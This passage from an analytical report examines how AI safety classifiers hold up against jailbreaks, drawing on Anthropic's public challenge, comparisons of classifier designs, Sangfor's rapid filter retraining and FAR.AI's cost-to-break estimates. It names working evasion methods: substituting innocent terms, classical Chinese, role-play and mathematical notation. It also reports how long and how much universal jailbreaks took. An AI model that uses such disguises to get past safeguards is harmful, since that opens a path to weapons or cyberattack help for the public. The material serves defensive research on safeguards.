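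In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get a model guarded by these classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. The system held for the first five days, but in the last two, four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. One method that worked was replacing dangerous terms with innocent ones, much as marketplace sellers use coded words.

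Anthropic points out that the demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real criminal might have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Still, the participants put in 3,700 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person, in a week. The number of hours needed to break a filter is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last when many people attack it.

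### The second generation

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, again by paying people to attack them. They counted a breach as serious if a single method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Attempts | Serious breaches | Breaches per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the first design |
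|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One check of the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two-stage check with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The probe in the final design is a very simple classifier that reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a conversation. The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run a model, and internal numbers are harder to manipulate than text. This makes sense because a disguised request gets through when the model can interpret it but a separate classifier can't, and a probe draws on the model's own processing.

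Testers spent 1,736 hours attacking the final design. They took 30 hours to find the only serious breach, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But one breach is too few to rank the designs with confidence. If the final design had been as weak as the first, the testers would have found about 3.7 breaches on average in the same number of attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it had been only as strong as the two-stage check without a probe, that chance would have been about 50%. The reduction in computation is much clearer than any gain in security over the previous design.

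The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Anthropic compares the final design's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured on only 5,000 conversations. The 0.073% in the table is a fairer comparison because it comes from the same study as the 0.05%.

Paid testers also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage check without a probe. Outside experts later found one, though it took considerable effort and automated tools. A test that finds no universal jailbreak may therefore mean only that the best attackers did not take part.

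Disguise also makes a model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one method of disguise and to 32.3% under another. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring a legibility limit for chatbots. The large gap between the two methods suggests that an attacker who keeps looking may find one that reduces accuracy less.

None of these counts factors in account enforcement. Testers of the final design made about 114 attempts an hour, or about 3,400 in 30 hours. If a company banned each account after 100 blocked requests, an attacker would need about 34 accounts to make that many attempts. That might stop a lone amateur, but according to Anthropic, Alibaba had thousands of fraudulent accounts.

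### Fast updates

A company can repair a filter quickly after each break instead of trying to build one that nobody can break. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Rapid Response* on six kinds of jailbreak. They took one successful example of each, had a language model write about 1,000 variations on it, and retrained a classifier on the results. This cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants the classifier had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

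Automatically written text patterns also worked well against the same kind of attack but did much worse on unseen variants, as blocklists usually do. The researchers had prepared those variants in advance, so the experiment does not show how well the repaired classifier would resist an attacker who was studying it. The experiment also assumes that the company notices successful attacks afterwards, by which time an attacker who needs only one answer already has it.

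The Chinese security company Sangfor has used fast filter updates on live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 new threats got past the company's filter between April and June 2026. Staff spent about two hours confirming each threat and collecting examples. Software then generated training data, retrained the filter and checked the result. The software closed 14 of the 15 gaps, usually in 16 hours and at most in 24, compared with the 40 to 90 hours staff had previously needed. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

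The table gives the filter's F1 score on six of the threats.

| New threat | Original filter | Just before its own update | After its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| False claims about territory | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Role-play | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
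| Requests in mathematical notation | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

Training on one threat did fairly little to prepare the filter for the next, as the middle columns show. But once trained on a threat, it kept a score of at least 0.95 on that threat through all the later updates. Sangfor retrains on all the old and new examples it has kept, which should help prevent the cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' game, where spammers went back to old tricks that the filter no longer caught.

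Three of the six threats were subjects the original filter had never been trained to block, so they may not reflect any change in users' behaviour. Operators also change their rules, which makes a filter trained on the old rules less accurate even if nobody tries to evade it. A new style can also cause false positives. The original filter caught 97% of harmful role-play requests, but only because it blocked most role-play requests, including 67% of the harmless ones.

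Sangfor keeps the human check partly to stop attackers from corrupting the training data, which remains a risk with self-training. Removing people from the discovery stage can also leave gaps. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that learns from unfamiliar jailbreaks and reached its best performance after a median of two update steps. In Ming and colleagues' tests, however, it never adapted to the two kinds of misinformation, because the requests did not look unusual.

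Faster repair helps less if discovery remains slow. If a trick works unnoticed for five days, cutting the repair time from 65 hours to 20 reduces the total time it works by only about a quarter, from 185 hours to 140. Ming and colleagues, who include Sangfor employees, do not report how long each threat went undetected.

### Do jailbreaks change faster than coded words?

Nobody has used the same method to measure how often new drug terms and new jailbreaks appear. Yuan and colleagues found about 28 new drug terms a month on criminal forums. Piet and colleagues got 76 usable texts from the jailbreak website in ten months, about eight a month, and Sangfor dealt with roughly seven new threats a month. These counts are hard to compare because a drug term is usually a word or two, a jailbreak can run to several paragraphs, and each of Sangfor's threats covers a whole family of requests.

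The loss of accuracy in an unchanged detector would be a better measure. The miss rate of Piet and colleagues' detector was about five percentage points higher after nine months. The closest result for coded words comes from JEDIS, which judges a word by its context. Its F1 score on Reddit was 0.05 lower when it was trained on an older drug forum, though the change of forum may explain part of the drop. Both losses are modest, perhaps because both detectors use the surrounding text, which changes less than any one word. A list of banned words would probably become outdated much faster.

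Jailbreaks may well change faster than coded words when companies respond quickly. Sellers have a reason to keep using a code that moderators know, because buyers still search for it. Someone using a jailbreak has no customers to keep, so they can drop it as soon as it fails. The slow drift in 2023 may be partly because companies were slow to block jailbreaks then.

### The price of breaking a filter

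The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of defeating the safeguards of four leading models. It ran the same automated attacks on each and looked for methods that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

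These prices assume that the attacker has little skill but already has FAR.AI's software. An expert could probably do better, and for some models expertise increased the number of working methods about tenfold. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, a universal jailbreak has in fact gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Even $14,000 is less than the largest reward Anthropic offered in its first test. The price difference between models still matters because it gives attackers a strong reason to switch to the cheapest one that can do the job.

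Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it reported testing. The Decoder reported in spring 2026 that one for GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker attributes recent improvements to companies' targeted investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. The speaker's team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse. The speaker also says that protection varies a lot between subjects, companies and types of access, so the five-hour figure may not hold for other harmful requests to the same model.
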